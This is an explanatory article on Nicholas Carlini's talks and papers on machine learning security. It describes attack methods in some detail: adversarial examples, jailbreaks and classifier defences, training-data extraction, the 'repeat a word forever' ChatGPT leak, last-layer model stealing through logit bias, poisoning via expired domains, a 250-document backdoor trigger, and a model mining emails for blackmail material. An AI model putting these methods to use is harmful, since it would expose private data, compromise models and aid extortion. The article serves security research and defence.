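# Nicholas Carlini's talks and interviews on AI security

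## Why defences keep failing: talks on adversarial examples, 2018 to 2025

Nicholas Carlini is a computer security researcher who attacks machine learning systems to find out whether their defences work. He earned a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018, advised by the security researcher David Wagner. His earliest conference talks, in 2014 and 2015, covered ways to bypass the protections that stop intruders from hijacking ordinary programs rather than AI systems. After the doctorate he joined Google Brain, a research group that later merged into Google DeepMind. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving after seven years because DeepMind's leadership had made it too hard to publish security research. In March 2025 he moved to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, initially for one year, and he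 was still there in June 2026.

The *Talks* list on Carlini's website includes talks to security engineers at USENIX Security and RSA, machine learning researchers at ICML, cryptographers at CRYPTO and specialists in dependable computing at DSN. He adjusts his explanations to the audience, and advises machine learning people to skip the start of his CRYPTO talk because he spends it telling cryptographers what a neural network is. Later he also spoke to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, and appeared on long podcasts. Between 2018 and early 2025 he told most of these audiences, in one form or another, that researchers keep publishing defences for machine learning models and the defences keep breaking.

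### The cat and the guacamole

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. For years Carlini explained the idea with a picture of a cat. In the version he showed in 2024, an image classifier labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After he changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the classifier labels it as guacamole with 99% confidence. The example was already in his slides for *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning* (2018), though by 2025 he was telling audiences that nobody worries about cats and guacamole.

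Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let x be the picture, y its correct label, f the model and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker looks for a small change d that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{d}\; L\big(f(x+d),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|d\|\le\varepsilon$$

The limit ε keeps the change small, commonly by letting each pixel move by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. To find the change, the attacker adapts the method that trained the model. Training computes the gradient, the direction of steepest change, with respect to the model's internal weights, and adjusts them to lower the loss. The attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, and adjusts them to raise the loss. A few dozen steps are usually enough, and a thousand take a minute or two.

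Such tiny changes can be enough because a picture has a great many pixels, and the attacker can push all of them in the harmful direction at once. In a toy model that adds up a million inputs with equal weights, random nudges mostly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Coordinated nudges add up in full, which makes their combined effect about a thousand times as large. A classifier can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against carefully chosen noise of the same size.

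A defender can try to make the gradient useless to an attacker, for example by rounding every pixel to a coarse value before passing the image to the model. Small changes to a pixel usually leave its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the standard attack makes no progress. Measured accuracy under attack is then very high, even though the misclassified images within distance ε may all still exist. An attacker who estimates the slope another way will find them again.

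*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. Of the 13 defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, nine claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model and offered no mathematical proof. Seven of those nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that a defence's design makes missing, random or numerically unusable. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still gets right when an attacker may alter them within the limit, fell to between 0% and 9% for the six. For three of them, that figure covers only the new technique, without the extra training that its inventors proposed to combine with it.

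The other two defences used that extra training, which goes by the name of adversarial training. The trainer attacks the model continually and teaches it the right answer for each adversarial example:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+d),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described above, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. The better of the two defences kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Athalye and his co-authors could not invalidate the claims made for it.

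### A test set for every defence

The paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2018, and Carlini used the accompanying plenary talk to ask why competent researchers had got their own results wrong. In the slides, Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the defenders had made a serious effort, since most of their papers spent about half their length on evaluation. Their mistake was to test their defences against existing attacks. They needed adaptive attacks, which are designed against a specific defence by someone who knows how it works. To show that a defence works, evaluators must therefore try hard to break it and fail.

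In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini (2019) described the difference between an ordinary evaluation and a security evaluation as a change in one line of code. An ordinary evaluation scores the model on a fixed set of test pictures, while a security evaluation scores it on A(pictures, model), where A is the attack. Because the attack takes the model as an input, each new model needs a new test, and no downloadable benchmark can settle whether it is robust.

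He gave a gentler version the same year as the keynote at CAMLIS (2019), a conference on machine learning in information security. According to the abstract, several hundred papers had proposed defences and others had quickly broken most of them. The talk covered common evaluation mistakes and then recommendations. A second ICML talk by Athalye and colleagues gives many of the practical recommendations, mostly sanity checks. An attack that takes many steps should do at least as well as an attack that takes one. Allowing larger changes should never help the defender. With no limit on the change, accuracy should fall to zero, because the attacker could replace the cat with a different picture. When a defence fails one of these checks, the attack has probably got stuck, and the defence's high accuracy reflects a weak attack.

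Defences kept failing despite this advice. In *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* (2021), Carlini reported on 13 more defences from the top machine learning conferences of 2018 to 2020. He and his co-authors broke all of them, reducing their robust accuracy to roughly zero. He quoted a reviewer who complained that the attacks were nothing new. Carlini took this as support for his view that the problem is how people test defences, since old attacks, properly tuned, still broke new ones.

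By 2022 he was calling the situation a crisis. His lecture *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, given at the Art of Robustness workshop, compared robustness research with image generation. Computer-generated pictures were crude in 2014, but by 2022 a model could draw a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike through Times Square. Robustness research had made little progress over about the same period. He argued that difficulty could not fully explain this, because cryptographers had also faced a hard problem and within six years had AES, an encryption standard he called "basically perfect". After more than six years, his own field was still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He acknowledged that researchers had learned how to evaluate defences properly if they tried. They could also now prove limited robustness guarantees even for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,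 which surprised him more than any other result.

Throughout the lecture, Carlini returned to three reasons for studying the field: to make models more robust in general, to withstand the worst possible attack, and to withstand practical attacks. He asked "Who even is the adversary here?" and then marked only the practical reason with "we still have a chance!" He wanted both attackers and defenders to do more work on systems that people actually use. As his own example, he presented a 2019 defence that he had helped to build, designed to detect when a user is in the middle of an attack, but he told the audience that he did not believe it worked.

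### The warning to alignment researchers

On 21 July 2024 Carlini spoke about the failure of defences to a new audience at the Vienna Alignment Workshop, which had 129 participants. *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, calls his talk "a stark warning". FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, posted the recording that September as *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*.

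Carlini first described how alignment research resembles research on adversarial examples. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request looks aligned, yet users can often get an answer by rewording it. So alignment researchers also need models to behave well in the worst case, but they have evidence only about normal use.

Carlini then explained why flaws should have been easier to find in his own field. People have to search for flaws in a compiled program one by one, but they can find flaws in an image classifier with gradient descent, which anyone who can train a model already knows how to run. Even so, defenders kept overestimating their defences. Carlini played a recorded demonstration with a defence published that year at IEEE S&P, a top security conference. The classifier had 92% accuracy on ordinary pictures. Under the paper's own attack, its accuracy rose to 100% on the sample he ran,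 a sign that the attack was faulty. After a one-character correction to the attack, accuracy fell to 5%.

Carlini said himself that one bad paper proves little, so he turned to the best work. In 2020, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 had been rising almost linearly, and extending the trend gave about 90% by 2024. Progress flattened out instead. This is better evidence than the single bad paper, since it does not depend on which papers he chose to attack. As a partial excuse, he suggested that defending against an attacker who knows the whole model and can change every pixel may have been too hard a problem to choose. But the field had set itself that problem, and over nine thousand papers had made barely any progress on it.

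Carlini thought alignment researchers face a harder problem. "Classify the picture correctly" is a precise goal, but nobody can write down a function that equals 1 exactly when a model has given bomb-making instructions. Even with such a function, an attack program would need a smooth version of it to optimize, and words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can. People then have to test models by hand. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend, because it offers far fewer possible inputs than images. Carlini agreed that it might, but worried that nobody would be able to tell. He said he could judge an image defence in two days, and doubted that anyone could do the same for a language model.

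He also defended the use of attackers to study accidents. He argued that if someone trying to make a model misbehave cannot do it, the model will not misbehave by chance either. That argument holds, but a determined attacker's success shows only that a failure exists, not how often ordinary use would trigger it, if ever. Someone could therefore accept everything Carlini said about attackers and still think the risk of accidents small. This objection does not affect his practical advice, which was to choose a problem whose solution does not require solving adversarial examples first.

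### Four tries

Carlini gave the fullest account of how he works in a February 2025 interview with Nathan Labenz for Cognitive Revolution's *The Adversarial Mind*. He said that, apart from attacks people type by hand, nearly every attack consists of choosing a quantity to increase and a procedure for increasing it. He prefers the simplest quantity because it lets him see what has gone wrong when the attack stalls. He looks for similarities between a defence and others he has broken, and for image classifiers his first or second idea usually works. If five or ten ideas fail, he is unlikely to find another.

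Carlini said that his record makes him look somewhat better than he is. He skips the many variations on adversarial training, because he expects their claims to be roughly right, and chooses odd-looking ideas he already suspects, so the defences he has broken are not a representative sample. He also has the advantage of moving second. A defender must commit to a design that stops every attack, and the attacker can then study that design for months. Data poisoning can reverse this order, which may favour the defender, because the attacker plants bad material before the developer trains on it.

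The interview also has his best-known piece of arithmetic. Adversarial training yields a robust accuracy of perhaps 50 to 70% against the kind of attack it trained on. For machine learning this is a fine result, given that undefended models score about zero. For an attacker, Carlini said, 70% means trying four times, and one of the tries will probably work. Each try succeeds with probability 0.3, so the chance of at least one success in four independent tries is

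$$1-0.7^{4}=1-0.2401\approx 0.76$$

Ten tries raise an attacker's chance of success to 97%. If a defence held 99.999% of the time, the attacker would need about 69,000 tries for an even chance.

Carlini's 76% figure assumes that the four attempts are independent. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which the attack fails, so at 70% the attack works on about three pictures in ten. An attacker who tries four different pictures chosen at random has a 76% chance that at least one works. But if the attacker must disguise one particular picture, repeating the same attack on it gives the same result every time, so the chance stays at 30%. Most real cases fall in between. Carlini's own comparison was with an attacker who has four different samples of malware and needs any one of them to get past the detector, and for that kind of attacker his figure is about right.

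Labenz pressed Carlini on openly released models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Some researchers had proposed models that resist retraining for harmful purposes. Students he advised had shown that such models could still be retrained, and he recognised in one of the proposals the same argument about awkward gradients that image defenders had made in 2017. So he wanted policymakers to know that, for now, nobody can prevent harmful retraining of an open model. He still favoured releasing open models. He pointed out that there is no compiler that can build only harmless programs either, and he feared a world in which a few companies control the technology. As a precedent, he cited the US government's treatment of strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, when it restricted exports, which he thought was wrong.

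Carlini acknowledged that the encryption precedent is imperfect, because everyone knew the limits of what encryption could do and nobody knows the limits of future models. He would probably not want everyone to have a model that could break into any government system in the world.

### Language models and layered classifiers

Carlini co-wrote the first follow-up to his Vienna forecast, the position paper *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. In it, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) caution that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Much of the paper concerns jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. With pictures, the limit ε gave everyone the same problem, but a jailbreak may be any text of any length, so two defences are hard to compare. People working by hand still found stronger attacks than automated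 search did, which leaves researchers without a dependable way to test defences. Scoring is unreliable too, because researchers commonly use a second language model to judge whether an answer was harmful, and a defence that used the same model as its filter would get a perfect score by construction. Later that year, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads.

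The best counterevidence comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters around a language model, one that checks what the user sends and one that checks the answer as the model produces it. The developers train both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In his 2018 plenary slides, Carlini warned that stacking weak defences usually fails unless someone can argue that each covers the others' weaknesses. Here there is such an argument, because the input filter can catch attempts to fool the output filter.

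Anthropic invited the public to break the system, and the contest was under way when Labenz interviewed Carlini. Entrants had to get past eight levels, and the prize was for a universal jailbreak, a single recipe that works on every forbidden question. Labenz reported that one person had passed all eight levels, but without a universal method. Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that protection this strong was still not enough for national secrets. It could stop people who copy a working recipe from a forum but could never devise one, and he counted that as real but partial progress. He had been stricter in 2018, when he said that making the attacker think harder was "not (usually) progress". The change fits his 2022 lecture, where practical attacks were the only remaining reason that might hold up.

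In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Perez and Sharma (2026) report a stronger system that uses less computation. A light filter screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive filter, which examines the question and answer together. This design, along with simple detectors that monitor the model's internal activity, cut computation fortyfold compared with running the second filter on everything. The system refused only 0.05% of production traffic. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model would give.

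That is a good result by Carlini's standard of trying to prove a defence wrong and failing, although the company that sells the model ran the test. Attackers can test a downloaded model in private as often as they like, but with a hosted service the defender can see every attempt, and can close accounts and update the filters in response. The result does not show that single answers are safe, since an attack that drew out seven of the eight answers would still count as a success for the defence.

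The gap between the two standards mattered in June 2026, when a jailbreak prompted the US government to act against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which went offline. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic classed it as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. By the measure in the classifier papers, the defence had therefore not failed. Willison also passed on a report that Carlini was among the staff due to meet the Commerce Department about the jailbreak.

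## Leaking, copying and using language models: talks and podcasts, 2020 to early 2025

In 2022 Carlini asked for more work on systems that people actually use. Two years later, in *Why you should write your own LLM benchmarks*, an episode of Latent Space, a podcast for software engineers, he described how he looks for such work. Whenever a new kind of system appears, he goes through a list of about ten bad things that could happen to it and asks which matter. Usually none do. The list includes training data extraction, model stealing and data poisoning, which became the attacks he explained most often to general audiences.

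### Getting training text back out

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in its training text, so it sometimes reproduces that text. Carlini used the MIT License as an example on Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast hosted by security engineers, in the episode *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2025). This software licence appears all over the web, and if a model is given the start of its disclaimer, the most likely continuation is the rest of the licence. Memorisation becomes a problem when the text is personal information, such as someone's phone number.

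At USENIX Security in 2021 Carlini presented an attack on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had released two years earlier. The attacker generates a great deal of text from more or less random prompts and then picks out the passages to which the model gave unusually high probability. High probability alone proves little, since any model can confidently continue "1, 2, 3, 4". The attacker therefore divides by the probability that a second language model gives the same passage x:

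$$s(x)=\frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

A high score suggests that the target model was trained on the passage. An ordinary file compressor can replace the second model. If the compressor can't shrink a passage but the target model assigns it a high probability, the passage is probably memorised.

Carlini says he and ten co-authors recovered hundreds of passages of training data from GPT-2, including personal details and links from leaked email dumps. According to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), sixteen of the passages held private individuals' contact details, and one random identifier came from a single training document. Some of the text had since disappeared from the web, so GPT-2 had become the main place to find it. The harm was small because GPT-2's training data was already public. Carlini told Security Cryptography Whatever that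 he worried more about cases like a hospital that trains a model on patients' scans and shares it with other hospitals. Image generators can also leak training data, which he discussed in TWIML AI's *Privacy and Security for Stable Diffusion and LLMs with Nicholas Carlini* (2023).

The GPT-2 attack verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of the training data. But when researchers who already had the training data prompted models with the beginnings of passages from it, the models could complete roughly 1% of the data. To explain the gap, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, ran the old attack on nine open models, generated a billion tokens from each, and searched the public training sets for exact matches at least 50 tokens long. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output matched, which gave hundreds of thousands to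 millions of distinct passages per model. So the old attack had worked well, but the people checking its output by hand with Google searches had missed most of the training data it recovered.

Under the same attack, ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed about 50 times more private than any earlier model. Nasr and his co-authors suspected that this was because of alignment training, in which OpenAI had taught the model to behave as a helpful assistant. Given a fragment of a web page, a model without this training continues the page, while an assistant replies to the fragment as if it were a message. The memorised page can still be in the weights, but ordinary prompts no longer make the model output it.

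Milad Nasr found a way around this while working on something else. When he asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it repeated the word many times and then produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. With this prompt, ChatGPT leaked text at 150 times the rate of earlier attacks and three times the rate of the model without assistant training. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues checked the output against nine terabytes of web text. They recovered more than ten thousand passages for $200.

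The trick worked on no other production model they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. The point about testing still applies to other chatbots, which may have memorised text even if they don't leak it in response to ordinary questions.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports experiments on models including GPT-2-XL and Llama 3 8B, using email addresses that each appeared exactly once in the training text. Adding or removing some people's details changed what the model memorised about others, so a company that honours one person's deletion request may change someone else's exposure.

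### Copying a model through its own interface

On the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Carlini argued from cryptography that model stealing is unsurprising. Cryptographers have spent decades designing functions whose outputs reveal nothing about a secret key. A neural network is also a function with secret numbers, its weights, but nobody designed it to hide them, so it would be very strange if it did so by luck.

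His CRYPTO 2020 talk showed how to get them out of small networks. The attack relies on ReLU, a simple operation that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With one hidden layer, such a network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Neuron j switches on where its inner sum crosses zero. It adds nothing to the slope of f on one side of that point and adds the vector a_j w_j on the other. The attacker finds an input at the crossing, measures the slope on both sides and subtracts one from the other. The contributions of all the other neurons cancel, which leaves neuron j's weights up to a scaling factor. Once the attacker has recovered a whole layer, they can attack the next one.

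Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, copied a 100,000-parameter network for reading handwritten digits in under an hour, with about three million queries. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2⁻²⁵ on any input. The attack requires high-precision inputs and outputs, a small network, and ReLU throughout. Carlini told Latent Space that none of these assumptions holds in practice. The attack's running time also grew exponentially with the number of neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), whose authors include the cryptographer Adi Shamir, eliminated this exponential growth and demonstrated the faster attack on a network with 1.2 million parameters.

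Carlini then came at the problem from the other end and asked how much he could steal from a commercial product as it stood. The answer was one layer, the last. In a language model this layer is a matrix W, which turns an internal vector g(p) of width h, computed from the prompt p, into a score for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z(p)=W\,g(p),\qquad W\in\mathbb{R}^{\,l\times h},\quad h\ll l$$

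Suppose the model's hidden width is 2,000 and its vocabulary is 50,000. Each answer is a list of 50,000 scores, but it is always a linear combination of the same 2,000 columns of W, so all possible answers lie in a 2,000-dimensional subspace. The attacker sends many prompts and stacks the score vectors side by side in a matrix Q. The first 2,000 answers are normally linearly independent. Every later answer is a combination of earlier ones, so the rank of Q stops growing at 2,000, the model's hidden width.

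Rounding errors blur the exact rank, so the attacker uses the singular value decomposition, Q = UΣVᵀ, and looks for the point where the singular values suddenly drop to almost nothing. The same calculation yields the layer itself, because

$$U\Sigma = W\,G$$

for some unknown h × h matrix G. The attacker can't get rid of G by looking at outputs, since a model with last layer WG and internal vectors G⁻¹g(p) would give exactly the same answers.

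Commercial services didn't return full score vectors, but OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to any token's score. An attacker could add a large bias to four unlikely tokens, which pushed them into the top five alongside the token that was originally most likely. The attacker could then compare their log probabilities with that token's and subtract the bias to get the differences between the original scores. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary, four tokens at a time, gave the full vector.

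In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission. They copied the last layer of two older models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and showed that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. Finding the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800, and copying their last layers would have cost an estimated $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the widths but asked the team not to publish those of GPT-3.5. Carlini told Latent Space that Google's lawyers first said "under no circumstances" when asked whether he could steal OpenAI's models, but agreed once OpenAI's lawyers had.

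Google and OpenAI both changed their services. OpenAI stopped returning log probabilities for requests that also set a bias, which makes the attack more expensive but still possible. Carlini saw this as a milestone because an attack had persuaded an AI company to make its product less useful. He argued that past attacks have shaped the design of processors and databases, but that GPT-4 would have been the same if adversarial machine learning had never existed. The concession was fairly small, though, since by his own account hardly anyone still used the bias setting. Carlini and colleagues also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer and no obvious way to reach the one before it. They left open whether such theft is any worse than distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.

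Cryptographers have continued to work on copying whole networks. Carlini and Shamir have since co-developed an attack for when the attacker sees only the network's final decision, not its scores. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether that attack is as fast as claimed. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses another of the old conditions, that the attacker knows the network's layout beforehand.

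### Buying a piece of the training data

Carlini didn't always think data poisoning was a realistic threat. He told Security Cryptography Whatever that the US government collected the standard set of handwritten digits around 1990, and that nobody was planting bad examples in it to attack the researchers who would use it twenty years later. He came to see the threat as realistic after developers began training on whatever they could find on the internet.

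Carlini gave his best account of the attack at the security conference ACSAC in 2023, in a talk called *Computer security in the age of large language models*. He explained that people who publish a dataset of five billion pictures release only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. But domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired one and put up different pictures. One slide about LAION, a widely used image collection, reads "So anyway I now own 0.01% of LAION." The next shows a few lines of code for his web server, which would send out poisoned data if a setting named "does_nicholas_feel_evil_today" were true.

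The setting stayed false, and the server answered every request with an error message. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that controlling at least 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost $60 a year. They bought six domains for each of ten datasets and, over six months, logged more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

To test whether such a small share matters, they trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 poisoned pictures, or 0.00025% of the total. The model mislabelled the chosen target picture 60% of the time. An attack meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both attacks used far fewer than the roughly 40,000 pictures that make up 0.01% of the dataset.

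Wikipedia has a related weakness. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but many developers train models on official snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits a page just before it is copied gets the edit into the snapshot, where it stays even after editors undo it on Wikipedia.

The researchers looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack and found none. Their main remedy was to publish a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every picture, so that a downloader can reject any that have changed. Six of the ten datasets adopted it. But websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures. By 2022 at least 175 million of LAION-400M's roughly 400 million pictures had changed since its release, apparently for innocent reasons, and a strict check would reject them all.

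Later, in October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues, including Carlini, reported that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a hidden trigger in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on over twenty times as much text as the smallest, but the extra clean text did not weaken the attack. So an attacker may need only a roughly fixed number of documents, which becomes an even smaller percentage of the training set as it grows.

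Some artists want to use poisoning in self-defence. Researchers at the University of Chicago built a tool that alters pictures slightly to stop models trained on them from learning the artist's style. Carlini sympathised with the aim but doubted that the protection would last, because the artist has to alter the picture first and the developer can choose a training method afterwards. Adding a little noise, or just training again, sometimes defeated the protection. He saw no harm in trying the tool for artists who would publish anyway, but he worried about those who posted their work only because they trusted the tool.

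### From toys to tools

Carlini attacked language models for years without thinking they were very useful. By the ACSAC lecture he had changed his mind, and he spent the first half of it telling security people to use them. A model might complete only 90% of a hard task, but he argued that this is good enough in many parts of security. GPT-4 could already write code that broke published defences against adversarial examples.

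Latent Space invited Carlini because of a popular blog post about his own use of models. He wrote it because he was irritated both by people who said programmers would be obsolete by 2024 and by people who said models could do nothing useful. He thought both groups argued from ideology without looking at what the models did. Because his job was to show that models have serious problems, he hoped people might believe him when he said they were useful anyway.

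His examples were modest. He used a model to learn just enough Docker, a tool for running programs in isolation, to do the one thing he needed. Another time, he had a model turn a compiled program into readable Python because he lacked the source code. The Python didn't run, but he could use it to work out where to look. When people said that models only repeat what others have done, he replied that about 90% of his research consists of things a million people have done before. A model can do those parts while he concentrates on the new part.

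It is harder to judge whether a new model is worth switching to, and for this he wanted people to write their own benchmarks. Public tests measure what their designers had in mind, and developers can train for them. He collected questions he had actually asked and wrote a small programming language to check the answers automatically. In one test, a model writes a C program that draws the American flag, the computer runs it, and a second model identifies the flag. He didn't want others to adopt his benchmark. He said that if even one user in a thousand wrote their own, there would be hundreds of new benchmarks, and developers would be unlikely to have trained for any of them. One of the hosts objected that people use chatbots in long conversations, while most tests consist of a single question. Carlini agreed and said he had a few longer tests but found them hard to score.

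He was more cautious about explaining how the models work. In an interview with the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, transcribed in Metacast's *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he described an OpenAI model that was trained to predict text but could play chess at a fairly high level from only the list of moves so far. Since it almost always made legal moves, he concluded that it must in some sense keep track of the board. But when he reached an ordinary position through a series of absurd moves, the model played another bizarre one. It had not been trained to win, so it continued the kind of game it had been shown. When the moves were written in an old-fashioned notation, it lost track of the board altogether.

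He thinks code has a similar problem, because a model trained on what people write will also repeat their mistakes. He had asked a model for code that used a database, and the result was open to SQL injection, an old attack in which the database treats a user's input as a command. He spotted and fixed the flaw, but someone who couldn't program would have missed it. He feared a world with ten times as much code and no more security experts to check it. Better models don't remove this worry, since people now use them to write far more code than anyone reads line by line.

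In the same interview, he suggested that a model probably couldn't write a program that would take him more than 20 minutes, but then recalled a counterexample. OpenAI's o1, released a few days before the recording, had solved in about two minutes a problem that had once taken him two or three hours, and its code ran ten times faster than his. As of late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

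Carlini explained his change of mind most fully in March 2025, the week before he joined Anthropic. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) wrote, "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." From about 2018 to 2021, he had told audiences that language models were fun toys with no practical use, and he still thought so after GPT-3. He had been fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word would become incoherent after a few paragraphs.

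Because he had been so wrong, he now recommended very wide error bars. He wouldn't be surprised if models beat human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if progress slowed to an ordinary pace. He still believed some fundamental obstacle would turn up, but had "no earthly idea" what it would be. He pointed to GPT-4.5, an expensive OpenAI model only slightly better than its predecessor, as a possible early sign.

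Carlini's five-year window runs until 2030, but so far the evidence has gone against a slowdown. Progress did not plateau after GPT-4.5. He also thought it somewhat unlikely that models would greatly speed up the building of better models, but AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code and does a growing share of their research. When he looked for a limit that models might be unable to cross, the best candidate he could find was producing new knowledge, but models have since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

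## Keynotes on the harms of language models, 2025

Carlini had two alternatives to Anthropic in early 2025. He had partly planned a security nonprofit, which interested several potential funders, and had briefly considered a university post. In his March statement, he said he could have the most impact at a company that trains large models, because he could influence the models' design before release. He also thought he was better at building things than at advising other people. The decision was easy to reverse, since he could leave after two months if the job went badly, whereas he would owe a nonprofit's donors two or three years of work.

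Carlini had just left one large company over its publication rules, so he had to explain why he trusted Anthropic. He thinks research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default. After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic staff, from co-founders to junior researchers, he believed they agreed and saw safety as something to share with competitors. He admitted he had received special assurances and didn't know whether anyone else would get them. "Never trust a company completely," he added. He didn't expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years, but said that if it looked possible after a year at Anthropic, he should probably rethink his decision.

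### Cheap attacks

In the week between the two jobs he wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), a 10,000-word essay addressed to himself as he was five years earlier. In 2019 OpenAI invited researchers to a dinner in San Francisco to discuss what GPT-2 might lead to. Carlini went as Google's representative, intending to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but only because it was too weak to hurt anyone. He now thinks he was "right for the wrong reasons" and that the guests who worried about its successors had the better argument.

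His own worry in the essay is mainly that models make fraud and surveillance cheaper. A criminal has to research a victim for hours or days to write a convincing email in the name of the victim's boss, so the effort is worthwhile only for valuable targets. A model could do the same research in minutes for a small fraction of the price, and Carlini noted that models had become 100 times cheaper in three years. Surveillance is similarly limited because governments must pay people to do it. Those people can also refuse or talk to the press, and replacing them with a model removes that check.

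On 6 June 2025 he made this argument at Stanford in "How LLMs could enable harm at scale", a keynote at FORC, a symposium on responsible computing. In the programme abstract (FORC, 2025), he promises to begin with some recent work as "proof-of-work" that he is a real researcher, then ask what worse harms to expect if models keep improving and how to prepare for them.

The research on that subject had come out in May. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will change which attacks are profitable. Suppose that a software flaw costs C to find and exploit, that it exposes N people, and that the attacker earns v from each on average. The attack pays when

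$$N\,v > C$$

While finding flaws requires paying an expert's salary, attackers need a very large number of victims to profit, so they concentrate on the most widely used software. They also need a way of making money that works on every victim, usually encrypting the victim's files and demanding a ransom. A model can lower the cost by finding easy flaws in thousands of programs that have only a few thousand users each. It can also increase the money made from each victim by reading their files and working out what that person would pay to keep secret.

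Carlini and his co-authors tested the second idea by giving a model the emails of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Without human help, the model found an executive who was having an affair with another employee. Carlini later explained to the COLM audience why he expected this to work on most people. One victim may have had an affair, another lied on a résumé, and a third cheated in an exam. Each kind of secret is uncommon, but there are many kinds. If there were twenty, and each applied independently to one person in ten, 88% of people would have at least one.

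The Enron test shows that a model can find such material, but not that victims would pay. Carlini and his co-authors also conceded that some of their attacks were still too expensive to run widely, though they expected falling prices to change that. They recommended several layers of defence so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. By November Carlini wrote of such attacks that recent malware had begun to do "exactly this". Willison (2025) reposted the passage on his blog the next day.

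In August Carlini gave a keynote at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara, California. Afterwards a cryptographer asked why Carlini was trying to recruit him to AI safety. The cryptographer said that cryptographers hadn't made the problem, and added, "I just want to work on my nicely scoped math proofs." Carlini admitted that he had no great counterargument. In October he told the audience at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in Montreal that they had no such excuse, because they had made the models.

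### Two protests at one coal plant

The COLM keynote lasted about fifty minutes, though Carlini had prepared eighty. The written version, *Are large language models worth it?* (2025), published on 19 November, restores some of what he cut. In the talk, he played a video of "Past Nicholas" presenting the cat and guacamole example, then moved on to harms he thought mattered more.

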